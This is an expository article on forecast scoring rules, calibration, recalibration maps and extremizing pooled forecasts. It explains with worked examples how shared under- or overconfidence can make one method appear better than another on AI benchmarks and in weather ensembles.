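# How shared miscalibration can make one method look better than another in AI benchmarks

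## Calibration, discrimination and the scores that mix them

Researchers compare AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions whose answers they know or will learn later. On many benchmarks, a system returns a probability, such as a 75% chance that a bill will pass or 90% confidence in its solution to a maths problem. The researchers score these probabilities against the outcomes and rank the systems by average score. Much of the mathematics of scoring comes from meteorology, where forecasters have long issued probabilities of rain.

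An average score of this kind combines how much information a forecaster has with how well its probabilities reflect that information. If all the systems in a comparison are underconfident, one of them can rise in the ranking just by giving more extreme probabilities.

In an invented example, two forecasters answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Both sort the questions into the same three groups, from least to most likely to be a yes, and differ only in the probability they assign to each group.

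| Questions in group | Cautious forecaster | Bold forecaster | Events that happened | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25% | 10% | 6 | 15% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% | 10 | 50% |
| 40 | 75% | 90% | 34 | 85% |

On the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, the bold forecaster beats the cautious one, 0.154 to 0.160. But anyone could have produced the bold forecaster's answers from the cautious one's, without reading the questions, by replacing 25% with 10% and 75% with 90%.

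### Calibration, discrimination and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the events it gives a 70% chance happen, and likewise for every other probability it uses. The cautious forecaster is underconfident, because its probabilities are closer to the base rate (the overall frequency of events, here 50%) than its information justifies. Events it gave a 75% chance happened 85% of the time. The bold forecaster is overconfident, because events it gave a 90% chance also happened 85% of the time. The bold forecaster scores better because its error is five percentage points, compared with ten for the cautious forecaster.

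Discrimination is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not, regardless of the forecasts' exact values. A common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen question where the event happened has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen question where it did not, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Both forecasters in the table have an AUC of 0.836 because AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts.

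A forecaster can have good calibration or good discrimination without having both. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (Guthrie and Franck, 2024) gives the example of the National Hockey League's 2020–21 season, in which home teams won 53% of games. Someone who gave the home team a 53% chance before every game would have been well calibrated, but their forecasts would not have distinguished the games home teams won from the ones they lost.

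Sharpness is the spread of the forecasts, or how far they concentrate near 0 and 1. It depends only on the forecasts, not on the outcomes. Guthrie and Franck call it boldness and measure it by the standard deviation, which in the table is 0.22 for the cautious forecaster and 0.36 for the bold one. (Some authors use "sharpness" for a quantity that does depend on outcomes and is closer to discrimination.) Any forecaster can increase sharpness by moving forecasts towards 0 and 1, so it counts in a forecaster's favour only if calibration holds. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, showed that between two calibrated forecasters, the one who puts more forecasts near 0 and 1 is, roughly, the better informed. If the forecasters are miscalibrated, more spread may not indicate better information.

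### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier = average of (p − y)²

The log score, in the form where lower is better, is the average of −ln(probability given to what happened). A forecast of 75% gets a Brier score of 0.0625 and a log score of 0.288 if the event happens, and 0.5625 and 1.386 if it does not. The two scores differ most at the extremes. A forecast of 0% for something that then happens gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log score.

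Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. The proof for the Brier score takes one line. Suppose the forecaster believes the chance is q and states p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on p, and the squared term is smallest when p = q. For the log score, the slope of the expected score in p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), which is negative below q and positive above it, so the minimum is again at q. Many natural-looking scores do not have their minimum at q. Under average absolute error, a forecaster who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so the score pushes forecasts to 0% or 100%.

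Moving probabilities closer to 0 or 1 can sometimes improve a proper score. Properness guarantees only that a forecaster cannot expect, given its own beliefs, to gain by misreporting them, not that those beliefs are accurate. The cautious forecaster may have reported exactly what it believed but underestimated the strength of its evidence.

With the actual frequency as q, a forecast of 75% in the group where 85% of events happened adds an average of (0.75 − 0.85)² = 0.01 per question to the score that the best single number, 85%, would get. A forecast of 90% adds 0.0025. The bold forecaster's score is therefore lower by an average of 0.0075 per question on the 40 questions in that group and, by symmetry, on the 40 in the lowest group. Averaged over all 100 questions, the difference is 0.006, which is the entire gap between 0.160 and 0.154.

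### Splitting the score into parts

Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, split the Brier score into terms that keep these effects apart. Group the N forecasts by stated probability. Let group k contain n_k forecasts of P_k, let f_k be the frequency of events in that group, and let r be the base rate. Then

Brier = Σ (n_k/N)(P_k − f_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − r)² + r(1 − r)

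The first sum measures miscalibration. Murphy calls it "reliability", although a high value is bad. The subtracted sum measures discrimination, which Murphy calls "resolution", and it grows as the groups' frequencies move away from the base rate. The remaining term, r(1 − r), is the uncertainty of the outcomes themselves, which no forecaster can affect.

For the cautious forecaster in the table, miscalibration is 0.8 × 0.10² = 0.008, discrimination is 0.8 × 0.35² = 0.098 and outcome uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.250. The total is 0.008 − 0.098 + 0.250 = 0.160. For the bold forecaster, only miscalibration changes. It falls to 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.002, which lowers the total to 0.154.

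Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a simpler way to reach the same terms. Replacing every forecast with the frequency of its group turns both forecasters' numbers into 15%, 50% and 85%, so both get a recalibrated Brier score of 0.152. The miscalibration term is the original score minus this recalibrated score, which is 0.008 for the cautious forecaster and 0.002 for the bold one.

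DeGroot and Fienberg use the terms calibration and refinement, where refinement combines discrimination with the uncertainty of the outcomes. They show that correcting a miscalibrated weather forecaster's numbers, without adding any meteorological information, produces a copy that outscores the forecaster. This holds for any miscalibrated forecaster and any strictly proper scoring rule (one where reporting the true belief is the only best choice). If forecasters may only use certain round numbers, the copy uses the best permitted one.

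*Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) proves that the split holds for every proper scoring rule, not just the squared error. It also shows that refinement is the lowest score anyone can reach while keeping the same sorting of cases into groups. The group frequencies reach that minimum under every proper rule, so 15%, 50% and 85% are also the best labels for the table's groups under the log score. They give a log score of 0.477, compared with 0.501 for the cautious forecaster and 0.487 for the bold one.

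Proper scoring rules can disagree about which of two calibrated forecasters is better when the forecasters sort the cases differently. DeGroot and Fienberg call one calibrated forecaster at least as refined as another if adding random noise to the first forecaster's predictions can reproduce the second's. In that case, all proper rules agree that the first is at least as good. Often neither forecaster is at least as refined as the other, and Foster and Hart construct two perfectly calibrated sequences of forecasts that the Brier score and another proper rule rank differently. Removing miscalibration therefore removes one cause of misleading rankings, but the ranking can still depend on the choice of score.

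Refinement also includes a loss that recalibration cannot repair. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example with two equally common kinds of case, one with a 90% chance of the event and the other with 10%. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Of that, 0.09 is unavoidable for anyone who knows only which kind of case it is, and the other 0.16 comes from ignoring the difference between the two kinds. Replacing every 50% with some other number would not remove the 0.16. In the paper's simulations, where the true probabilities were known, recalibration brought the miscalibration term close to zero but left this information loss essentially unchanged.

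Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that calibration error and refinement error reach their minima at different times during the training of a single neural network. Stopping training when the total loss is lowest therefore gives a network that minimizes neither. They propose choosing the stopping point by refinement error and correcting calibration afterwards.

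### Changing the scale: extremizing and recalibration maps

Most corrections work on log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which range from minus infinity to plus infinity and are zero at a probability of 50%. A probability of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, so its log-odds are ln 3 ≈ 1.099, while a probability of 25% has log-odds of about −1.099.

Extremizing means moving probabilities toward 0 or 1, usually by multiplying their log-odds by a number above 1. Doubling the log-odds of 75% gives 2.197, which is odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. Likewise, 25% becomes 10% and 50% stays at 50%, which matches the bold forecaster's numbers exactly.

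Extremizing moves a forecast away from 50%, but an underconfident forecast is too close to the base rate, so extremizing can move it in the wrong direction. Suppose the base rate is 10% and an underconfident forecaster says 20%. The forecast should be higher, but extremizing it by doubling the log-odds lowers it to 6%.

A recalibration map is a function of the stated probability alone, fitted on past outcomes, that corrects miscalibration. Platt scaling, the standard version for yes-or-no questions, multiplies the log-odds z (or a classifier's raw output) by a slope a and adds a shift b:

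new p = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

The analyst picks a and b to minimize the log score on outcomes set aside for fitting. For the cautious forecaster in the table, the best values are a = 1.58 and b = 0, so 75% becomes 1.58 × 1.099 = 1.74 in log-odds, or 85%. The shift b handles cases like the 10% base rate above. If b were 0.5, the 75% forecast would become 90% instead of 85%, and the 25% forecast would become 23% instead of 15%.

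Temperature scaling drops the shift and works for questions with more than two possible answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, divide a network's raw outputs by a single temperature T before converting them to probabilities. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes the equivalent operation of raising each probability to the power β = 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. For the table's 75% forecast, the fitted β is again 1.58 (T = 0.63), and the rescaled forecast is 0.75^1.58 / (0.75^1.58 + 0.25^1.58) = 0.85. For three answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, a β of 2 gives 78%, 20% and 2%.

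Mattei and Loureiro trace this idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the fitted β to test calibration. A value above 1 meant, in Cox's words, that the probabilities "do not vary enough", which is underconfidence, and a value below 1 meant that they vary too much.

Isotonic regression assumes no formula and finds the step function that fits past outcomes with the least squared error while never decreasing as the stated probability rises. In the table, the group frequencies already rise from 15% to 50% to 85%, so isotonic regression returns them unchanged, and a forecast of 75% becomes 85%. It merges neighbouring groups whose frequencies are out of order. If 100 forecasts of 60% came true 70% of the time and 100 forecasts of 65% came true 60% of the time, both would become 65%.

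That freedom can make predictions worse when data are scarce. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado fitted a flexible order-preserving map to a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees, using a small set of German credit records. The log score on new cases worsened from 0.52 to 0.63. Guo and colleagues found the one-parameter correction hard to beat on image classifiers.

### Which measures move

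Miscalibration has its own popular measure, the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts forecasts into bins by stated probability, takes the gap between average forecast and actual frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps by bin size:

ECE = Σ (n_k/N) |average forecast in bin k − frequency in bin k|

For questions with several possible answers, researchers usually calculate expected calibration error only for the answer with the highest probability. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins and measured an error of 16.5% for one network on a 100-category image task, which fell to 1.3% after temperature scaling.

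ECE is a rough measure of calibration. Suppose one bin holds 100 forecasts of 62%, of which 68 come true, and 100 forecasts of 68%, of which 62 come true. Each set is off by six points, but the errors cancel, so the bin's error is zero. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, found that the ranking of recalibration methods changed drastically with the details of the calibration measure. A low ECE is also little evidence of knowledge, as the hockey forecaster shows. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, argue for testing forecasters on the Brier score because anyone can make a calibration score as small as they like. However, they say that only the refinement part of the Brier score is evidence of expertise.

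The table below compares the two forecasters with the version whose forecasts are 15%, 50% and 85%. For accuracy, a forecast at or above the threshold counts as a "yes".

| Measure | Cautious | Bold | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.160 | 0.154 | 0.152 |
| Log score (lower is better) | 0.501 | 0.487 | 0.477 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0 |
| AUC | 0.836 | 0.836 | 0.836 |
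| Accuracy, threshold 50% | 78% | 78% | 78% |
| Accuracy, threshold 80% | 50% | 78% | 78% |

An order-preserving change of scale alters the Brier score, the log score and the calibration error. It does not change the AUC unless it merges different forecasts into ties, as isotonic regression sometimes does. Accuracy stays the same only if no forecast crosses the decision threshold. At a threshold of 80%, the cautious forecaster never predicts yes, and rescaling its forecasts raises its accuracy by 28 points. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that moving the threshold would have the same effect, because any yes-or-no rule based on the rescaled forecasts can also be based on the original ones.

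When questions have more than two possible answers, temperature scaling can change which of two questions has the more confident top answer. It never changes which answer comes out on top, so accuracy stays the same. For example, suppose one question has probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, and another has 48%, 26% and 26%. The first question has the more confident top answer, but at β = 2 the top probabilities become 51% and 63%, so the second question does. Temperature scaling can therefore change an AUC that tests whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on multiple-choice questions, even though it cannot do so on yes-or-no forecasts.

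## How a shared bias turns a change of scale into an apparent gain

For each question, let q be the calibrated probability given everything a method knows, and let p be the probability it reports. Averaging the earlier one-line proof over all questions gives

expected Brier score = E[q(1 − q)] + E[(p − q)²]

where E means the average over questions. The first term is refinement, which depends only on what the method knows and falls as better information moves q further from the base rate. The second is miscalibration, or scale error, which anyone who knows how p relates to q can remove. The difference between two methods' scores is therefore a difference in knowledge plus a difference in scale error, and the scores alone do not reveal how much of each.

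Suppose the base rate is 50% and a method is underconfident in a regular way:

log-odds(p) = b × log-odds(q), with b below 1

If b is 0.5, a method whose information justifies a forecast of 80% reports 67%. Multiplying the reported log-odds by a factor a changes the slope from b to ab. While ab is below 1, raising a moves every forecast closer to its q, so the scale error shrinks. The error reaches zero at a = 1/b and grows again beyond that, because the forecasts become too extreme.

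For example, suppose a method's information justifies probabilities of 80% on half the questions and 20% on the other half, but the method reports 65% and 35%. Its slope b is 0.447, so the best multiplier is 1/b, or 2.24.

| Log-odds multiplied by | Forecast when q is 80% | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 65% | 0.1825 |
| 1.77 | 75% | 0.1625 |
| 2.24 | 80% | 0.1600 |
| 3 | 86% | 0.1642 |
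| 4.76 | 95% | 0.1825 |
| Very large | 100% | 0.2000 |

Any multiplier between 1 and 4.76 improves the score. A researcher could pick one almost carelessly and still report a gain.

### A better-informed method that loses

Suppose a researcher uses this method as the baseline for testing two new ones. Method B's predictions contain the same information as the baseline's, but its probabilities are 75% and 25%. Method C's predictions contain more information, enough to justify 90% and 10%, but its probabilities are 62% and 38%.

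| | Baseline | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability its knowledge justifies (q) | 80% or 20% | 80% or 20% | 90% or 10% |
| Probability it reports (p) | 65% or 35% | 75% or 25% | 62% or 38% |
| Knowledge term, q(1 − q) | 0.1600 | 0.1600 | 0.0900 |
| Scale error, (p − q)² | 0.0225 | 0.0025 | 0.0784 |
| **Brier score as reported** | 0.1825 | 0.1625 | 0.1684 |
| **Brier score after recalibration** | 0.1600 | 0.1600 | 0.0900 |
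| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

On the raw scores, B improves on the baseline by 11% and C by 8%, so B looks like the better method. After recalibration, B's advantage over the baseline disappears and C scores far better than both. The log score gives the same misleading order before recalibration (0.507 for B, 0.527 for C and 0.555 for the baseline). C's forecasts are so underconfident that rounding them all to 0% or 100% would improve its Brier score to 0.10.

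B gains because the baseline is underconfident too. Against a calibrated baseline reporting 80% and 20%, B would lose.

A significance test would not prevent a researcher from mistaking B's higher score for a gain in knowledge. B beats the baseline by 0.06 on the 80% of questions where both lean toward the correct answer and loses by 0.14 on the rest, for an average gain of 0.02. On 1,000 independent questions, that gain would be almost eight standard errors from zero. The gain in score is real, and more questions would only confirm it.

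A shared bias does not always reverse a ranking. C loses to B only if it reports less than about 63%. At 65%, the same forecast as the baseline, C would score 0.1525 and still win, because its advantage in knowledge is large. A method whose knowledge justified 82%, compared with 80% for B, would lose to B if it reported anything below 69.8%. The smaller the difference in knowledge, the less underconfidence it takes to reverse the ranking.

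Applying one multiplier to every method does not solve the problem, because the methods are underconfident to different degrees. Doubling every method's log-odds gives 0.161 for the baseline, 0.170 for B and 0.120 for C. This ranks C first but B behind the baseline, even though B's predictions and the baseline's are equally informative.

### Why averaging calibrated forecasts gives an underconfident one

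Underconfidence can also come from how a system pools forecasts, which means combining several forecasts of the same event into one. The simplest method, the linear pool, averages the probabilities, with or without weights.

Suppose two forecasters each see a separate signal that points the right way 70% of the time, and the base rate is 50%. Each correctly forecasts 70% or 30%. If both forecast 70%, the evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3 twice, giving odds of 49 to 9, or a probability of 84.5%, but the average forecast is 70%. If they disagree, the evidence cancels and the average of 50% is right.

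*Combining Probability Forecasts* (Ranjan and Gneiting, 2010) proved the general result that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is miscalibrated and lies too close to the base rate. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) extended the theorem to forecasts of quantities such as economic growth.

The reason is visible in the slope of a straight line that predicts outcomes from forecasts. For a calibrated forecast, the slope is 1: when the forecast rises by ten points, so does the frequency of the event. For the equal-weight average m of two calibrated forecasts X₁ and X₂, the slope is

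1 + E[(X₁ − X₂)²] / (4 Var(m))

The slope exceeds 1 if the forecasters disagree on any question, because averaging reduces the variation in the forecasts more than it weakens their link to the outcomes. In the example, the forecasters disagree by 40 points on 42% of questions. The slope is 1.72, so an average forecast of 70% moves to 84.5%, which is 1.72 times as far from 50%.

Satopää and Ungar also compare the average with the best forecast anyone could make from the individual reports. That forecast varies at least as much as the boldest forecaster's, while a weighted average never varies more than the boldest forecaster's. They make the same criticism of the median, arguing that both methods treat differences between forecasters as measurement error to cancel out, when the differences may come from separate pieces of evidence that should add up.

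### Linear pools and log-odds pools

The log-odds pool averages the forecasters' log-odds and converts the result back into a probability. This probability is usually closer to 0% or 100% than the linear pool's. For forecasts of 60% and 95%, the linear pool gives 77.5% and the log-odds pool gives 84.2%. Log-odds change quickly near 0% and 100%, so the 95% forecast affects the result more than it does in the linear pool.

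With two equally weighted forecasts, the log-odds pool is never closer to 50% than the linear pool, but with more than two it can be. For example, three forecasts of 80% and one of 1% give a linear pool of 60% and a log-odds pool of 47%. The difference between the rules also depends on how much the forecasters disagree. For forecasts of 60% and 65%, both rules give 62.5% to the nearest tenth of a point.

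*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), which studies pools of language-model forecasts, notes that the log-odds mean amounts to what some call extremizing the arithmetic mean. If the log-odds pool beats the linear pool on a benchmark, part of the gain may therefore come from its bolder forecasts. For the pair above, multiplying the linear pool's log-odds by 1.35 also gives the log-odds pool's 84.2%.

Some of the gain may come from something other than boldness, because the two rules can order questions differently. The linear pool ranks a question with forecasts of 60% and 95% below one with two forecasts of 78%, but the log-odds pool ranks it above. No change of scale can turn one order into the other. To find out which rule combines the forecasts better, a researcher has to recalibrate both pools before comparing them.

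*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* also reports that researchers have advocated the log-odds mean as the standard for calibrated forecasters with independent evidence. Under those assumptions, though, Bayes' rule gives the sum of the log-odds when the base rate is 50%, not their mean. The log-odds pool is more extreme than the linear pool when forecasters disagree, but when they agree it returns the forecast they share, so two forecasts of 70% still give 70%.

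### Reasons for extremizing an average

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two reasons why average forecasts tend to be too cautious. *Robust recalibration of aggregate probability forecasts using meta-beliefs* (Peker and Wilkening, 2022) summarizes both.

Because probabilities stop at 0% and 100%, errors near either end of the scale can push an average forecast only towards the middle. Suppose the right forecast is 95% and forecasters err by ten points in either direction. Half say 85%. The other half would say 105% but have to stop at 100%, so the average is 92.5%.

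The other is that each forecaster knows only part of what the group knows. A sensible forecaster with little information stays close to the base rate, so the average of many such forecasts is also close to it. Baron and colleagues give the example of a group in which everyone says 60% for different reasons. Someone who knew all those reasons would have "a right to much higher confidence".

A third cause, which Peker and Wilkening mention, is that people tend to overestimate the chance of rare events and underestimate the chance of very likely ones. This is a shared bias like the one in the three-method example. Because people err in the same direction, averaging their estimates does not remove the error.

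Of the three causes, only partial knowledge involves combining information. A multiplier fitted to past outcomes corrects for all three at once, and its size does not show which one is responsible. A best multiplier of 2 could come from two calibrated forecasters with separate signals, as in the 70% example, or from two forecasters who saw the same signal and both reported half the log-odds it justified.

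### The partial-information account

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) model partial knowledge mathematically in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*. They assume that every forecaster is calibrated and that forecasts differ only because forecasters use different information.

A basket holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters estimate the chance that it is two-headed. Each sees one flip of that coin come up heads. Heads is twice as likely with the two-headed coin, so each forecaster says 2/3. If both saw the same flip, the right combined forecast is also 2/3. If they saw separate flips, the odds double twice, to 4 to 1, and the right combined forecast is 4/5. The two reports are the same in either case, so no formula that uses only the reports can be right in both.

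Their main model treats all the evidence about an event as a pool of tiny positive and negative pieces. The event happens if the total is positive, and each forecaster sees the sum of some of the pieces. In the symmetric version, each of N forecasters sees a share δ of the pool, and any two of them have a fraction λ of that share in common. The model uses the probit scale, which is similar to log-odds. On that scale, the best forecast anyone can make from the reports is the average multiplied by

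g√(1 − δ) / √(1 − gδ), where g = N / (1 + (N − 1)λ)

The number g works like a count of separate forecasters. It equals N if they have nothing in common and 1 if they have everything in common. The table applies the formula to five forecasters who each see a tenth of the evidence and all say 60%.

| Fraction of information in common (λ) | Multiplier | Best combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.71 | 96% |
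| 20% | 3.10 | 78% |
| 50% | 1.73 | 67% |
| 90% | 1.09 | 61% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 60% |

The same five reports are consistent with any probability from 60% to 96%, depending on how much information the forecasters share. An analyst can estimate this overlap from how similar the forecasts are, since people with the same information tend to give the same answer. Five forecasts on one question provide little evidence of the overlap, and a long record of forecasts on many questions is much better.

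Satopää and colleagues conclude that extremizing should increase with the number and diversity of forecasters and decrease with collaboration and shared sources. They use this to explain why teams of superforecasters, the top 1% of participants in a large forecasting project, needed little or no extremizing. The members were well informed and worked together, so each forecast already included most of what the team knew.

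Under the model's assumptions, which include calibrated forecasters and a base rate of 50%, a small amount of extremizing is a good bet when forecasters hold different amounts of information. In that case, the multiplier that would match the forecast of someone with all the group's information is above 1 more than half the time. But on a single question it can take any value, even a negative one, so the model does not show that extremizing improves every forecast.

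### Where the factor √3 comes from

An analyst without past outcomes cannot fit a multiplier and must take one from elsewhere. One candidate is √3, about 1.73, from *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021). They looked for a rule that performs acceptably even if an adversary chooses how information is spread among the experts.

Each expert gives the best estimate of some quantity from the information they have. The person combining the estimates knows them and the prior, which is the quantity's overall expected value, but not how the experts' information overlaps. Neyman and Roughgarden average the estimates and extremize away from the prior:

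combined estimate = prior + d × (average − prior)

They measure success as a share of the largest possible reduction in squared error, compared with always answering with the prior. Someone who knew every expert's evidence and how it fitted together would achieve that largest reduction. For k experts, the multiplier with the best guarantee their proof yields is

d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1)

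This gives 1.29 for two experts, 1.58 for seven and 1.62 for ten, and it approaches √3 as the number of experts grows. With seven experts, picking one expert at random guarantees 14% of the possible reduction, averaging guarantees 25%, and averaging then extremizing guarantees 31%.

The multiplier is a compromise between two opposite cases. Suppose the quantity is the sum of k pieces of evidence. If each expert sees a different, independent piece, multiplying the average by k recovers the sum. If the experts all have the same evidence and each already knows the sum, the right multiplier is 1. A number near 1.7 limits the error from not knowing which case applies, but it is not an estimate of how underconfident any actual group of forecasters is.

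The guarantee also needs an assumption that Neyman and Roughgarden call projective substitutes, which means roughly that additional evidence has diminishing returns. More exactly, for any two groups of experts, telling both groups one more expert's evidence must never make the first group worse at predicting the second's estimate. The assumption rules out cases where pieces of evidence are useful only together. For example, two experts might each see one random bit when the question is whether the bits differ. Each expert says 50%, and no multiplier can recover the answer that the two bits give together.

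Neyman and Roughgarden's proof does not cover multiplying the log-odds of a probability by √3, as some analysts do. Their rule multiplies the distance between the average estimate and a known prior by √3. Applied directly to an average probability of 85% with a prior of 50%, it would give 111%. Multiplying the log-odds instead gives a valid probability, 95%, but the proof's guarantee no longer applies. This method also moves the probability away from 50%, even when the prior is not 50%.

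The formula gives a multiplier of 1 for a single expert, so it provides no reason to extremize one calibrated forecaster's predictions. An underconfident forecaster may still score better with a multiplier of √3. In the three-method example, this multiplier changes the baseline's 65% forecasts to 74.5% and lowers its Brier score to 0.163, nearly reproducing Method B. But in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), the same multiplier worsened the Brier score of a group of language-model forecasts from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

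### When extremizing is the correct inference

The example of the two forecasters who say 70% or 30% shows when it is fair to criticize extremizing as just a trick for improving scores. The table compares their average with an extremized version that doubles the average's log-odds, turning 70% into 84.5%.

| | Brier score of one forecaster | Brier score of the average | Brier score of the extremized average |
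|---|---|---|---|
| Separate signals | 0.210 | 0.193 | 0.181 |
| The same signal | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0.231 |

When two forecasters have separate signals, averaging their forecasts underuses the combined evidence, and extremizing corrects this. The result is calibrated and is the best forecast anyone could make from the two reports. When both have the same signal, the second report adds no information, so extremizing makes the forecasts overconfident. Extremizing does more harm in this case than good in the first, because forecasters with the same signal always agree and the error affects every question.

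Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, explain extremizing as a correction for double counting. Each forecast includes some weight on the prior, so averaging counts the prior once for every forecaster. In one of their models, forecasters estimate how often borrowers default and start with no view about the rate. A forecaster who has seen only two borrowers, both of whom defaulted, gives the next one a 75% chance of defaulting. If two forecasters each say 75% after seeing different pairs of borrowers, all four borrowers have defaulted, and the right forecast is 83%.

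Shared information weakens this argument, and Lichtendahl and colleagues expect sharing to be common. Experts often have similar training, and statistical models often pick up on similar features of their training data. In some of the models Lichtendahl and colleagues study, the best forecast for certain combinations of reports is closer to the prior than the average is. But a policy of always compressing the average of calibrated forecasters cannot help, because the slope derived earlier is never below 1.

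The direction of extremizing also matters. Peker and Wilkening consider forecasters who share a prior of 70% and then receive private evidence. If two of them have independent evidence and both say 60%, each has seen evidence for "no". Removing the double-counted prior gives a combined forecast of 49%, whereas doubling the log-odds of 60% gives 69%, almost back to the prior. Peker and Wilkening propose estimating the prior by also asking each forecaster to predict the group's average. In their model, a forecaster with no private evidence expects that average to equal their own forecast, so the value at which the two answers are equal estimates the prior.

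Even when extremizing is correct, the new information comes from pooling the forecasts, and extremizing only corrects the average's confidence. With separate signals, the plain and extremized averages both have an AUC of 0.784, compared with 0.70 for one forecaster. No rescaling of a single forecaster's reports could improve their score from 0.210 to 0.181, because they are already calibrated. If two underconfident forecasters had seen the same signal, rescaling either one's reports would do as well as extremizing their average.

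The useful comparison is therefore between the extremized pool and a recalibrated single forecaster. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) made a similar comparison with language models, and in most groups a recalibrated single model did worse than the best pooled pair.

### Overconfident methods and the value of softening

When all the methods are overconfident, moving their forecasts toward 50% improves their scores. Suppose a method has enough information to justify forecasts of 70% or 30%, but it reports 95% or 5%. Its Brier score is 0.2725, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always forecasting 50%. A second method with the same information reports 85% or 15% and scores 0.2325. A third has enough information to justify 75% or 25% but reports 99% or 1%, and it scores 0.2451. The second method beats the third despite having less information. Recalibrating both reverses their order, because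 the second then scores 0.21 and the third 0.1875.

Averaging forecasts is one way to make them less confident. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that linear pooling, which averages forecast distributions, tends to increase their dispersion, or spread. If the individual forecasts are too narrow, the extra spread can correct them. A pool of overconfident forecasters can then look good partly because the combined forecast is less confident than the individual ones.

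In the next table, two forecasters again have separate signals that point the right way 70% of the time. They have the same knowledge in every row and differ only in how boldly they report it.

| Each forecaster reports | Brier score of one forecaster | Brier score of the average | Apparent gain from pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% or 40% (underconfident) | 0.220 | 0.216 | 0.004 |
| 70% or 30% (calibrated) | 0.210 | 0.193 | 0.017 |
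| 85% or 15% (overconfident) | 0.233 | 0.181 | 0.051 |
| Any of these, with both columns recalibrated | 0.210 | 0.181 | 0.029 |

Pooling adds the same information in each case, worth 0.029 on the Brier score. The raw comparison shows almost no gain for the underconfident pair and nearly twice that amount for the overconfident pair. The overconfident forecasters' average is almost perfectly calibrated because the underconfidence that averaging introduces happens to offset their overconfidence. About 44% of their apparent gain comes from this correction, which a recalibration map could have made for either forecaster alone.

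## Simulations and past forecasts in meteorology: combined models against recalibrated single models

Weather centres run each forecast many times from slightly different starting conditions, producing a set of runs called an ensemble. The forecast probability of rain, for example, is the share of runs that produce rain. Ensembles from a single model are often overconfident because the runs lie too close together, around the wrong value. A multimodel ensemble pools runs from several models. Their forecasts differ, so the pooled runs cover a wider range, and they usually score better than runs from a single model.

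Here the shared bias is overconfidence, which favours methods that make forecasts less confident, such as pooling or averaging several neural networks. A weather centre could also make its forecasts less confident by widening the spread of its own model's runs, without needing runs from other centres. Meteorologists therefore had a practical reason to ask how much of a multimodel's advantage comes from information in the extra models and how much from the wider spread.

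### A simulation with known probabilities

A combination of forecast models can beat the best model it contains, even if that model is consistently better than the others. Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller (2008) tried to explain this in *Can multi‐model combination really enhance the prediction skill of probabilistic ensemble forecasts?* using synthetic forecasts, for which they could set each model's skill and overconfidence separately.

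Weigel's *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales* describes a later version of the simulation. The outcome x might be a season's average temperature, measured as a departure from normal, and f_i is what run i of a model predicts:

x = μ + ε_x

f_i = μ + ε_β + ε_i

The signal μ is the predictable part of the weather, such as the effect of an unusually warm ocean, and ε_x is the unpredictable part. The error ε_β shifts all of a model's runs by the same amount, and ε_i differs from run to run.

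easyVerification's *Create Example Forecast-Observation Pairs*, the documentation for a software version, gives the variances. If outcomes have a variance of 1, the signal has variance α², the unpredictable weather 1 − α², the shared error β² and the differences between runs 1 − α² − β². When β is zero, the runs vary around the signal exactly as much as the outcome does, so the ensemble is calibrated (meteorologists say "reliable"). Raising β moves the ensemble off centre and narrows it at the same time.

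The original simulation was slightly different. In *R/ToyModel.R*, a program based on it, each run contains a fraction of the outcome, including the unpredictable part. If the runs shared no error, averaging enough of them would reveal the outcome exactly.

Weigel and colleagues found that a multimodel could beat its best member only if the single-model ensembles were overconfident. Pooling the ensembles then widens the forecast spread and lets the models' separate errors partly cancel. Even a poor model could help, but Weigel adds that this is true only if overconfidence is what makes it poor. A seasonal model that cannot simulate El Niño lacks part of the signal, so adding it to models that can would reduce skill.

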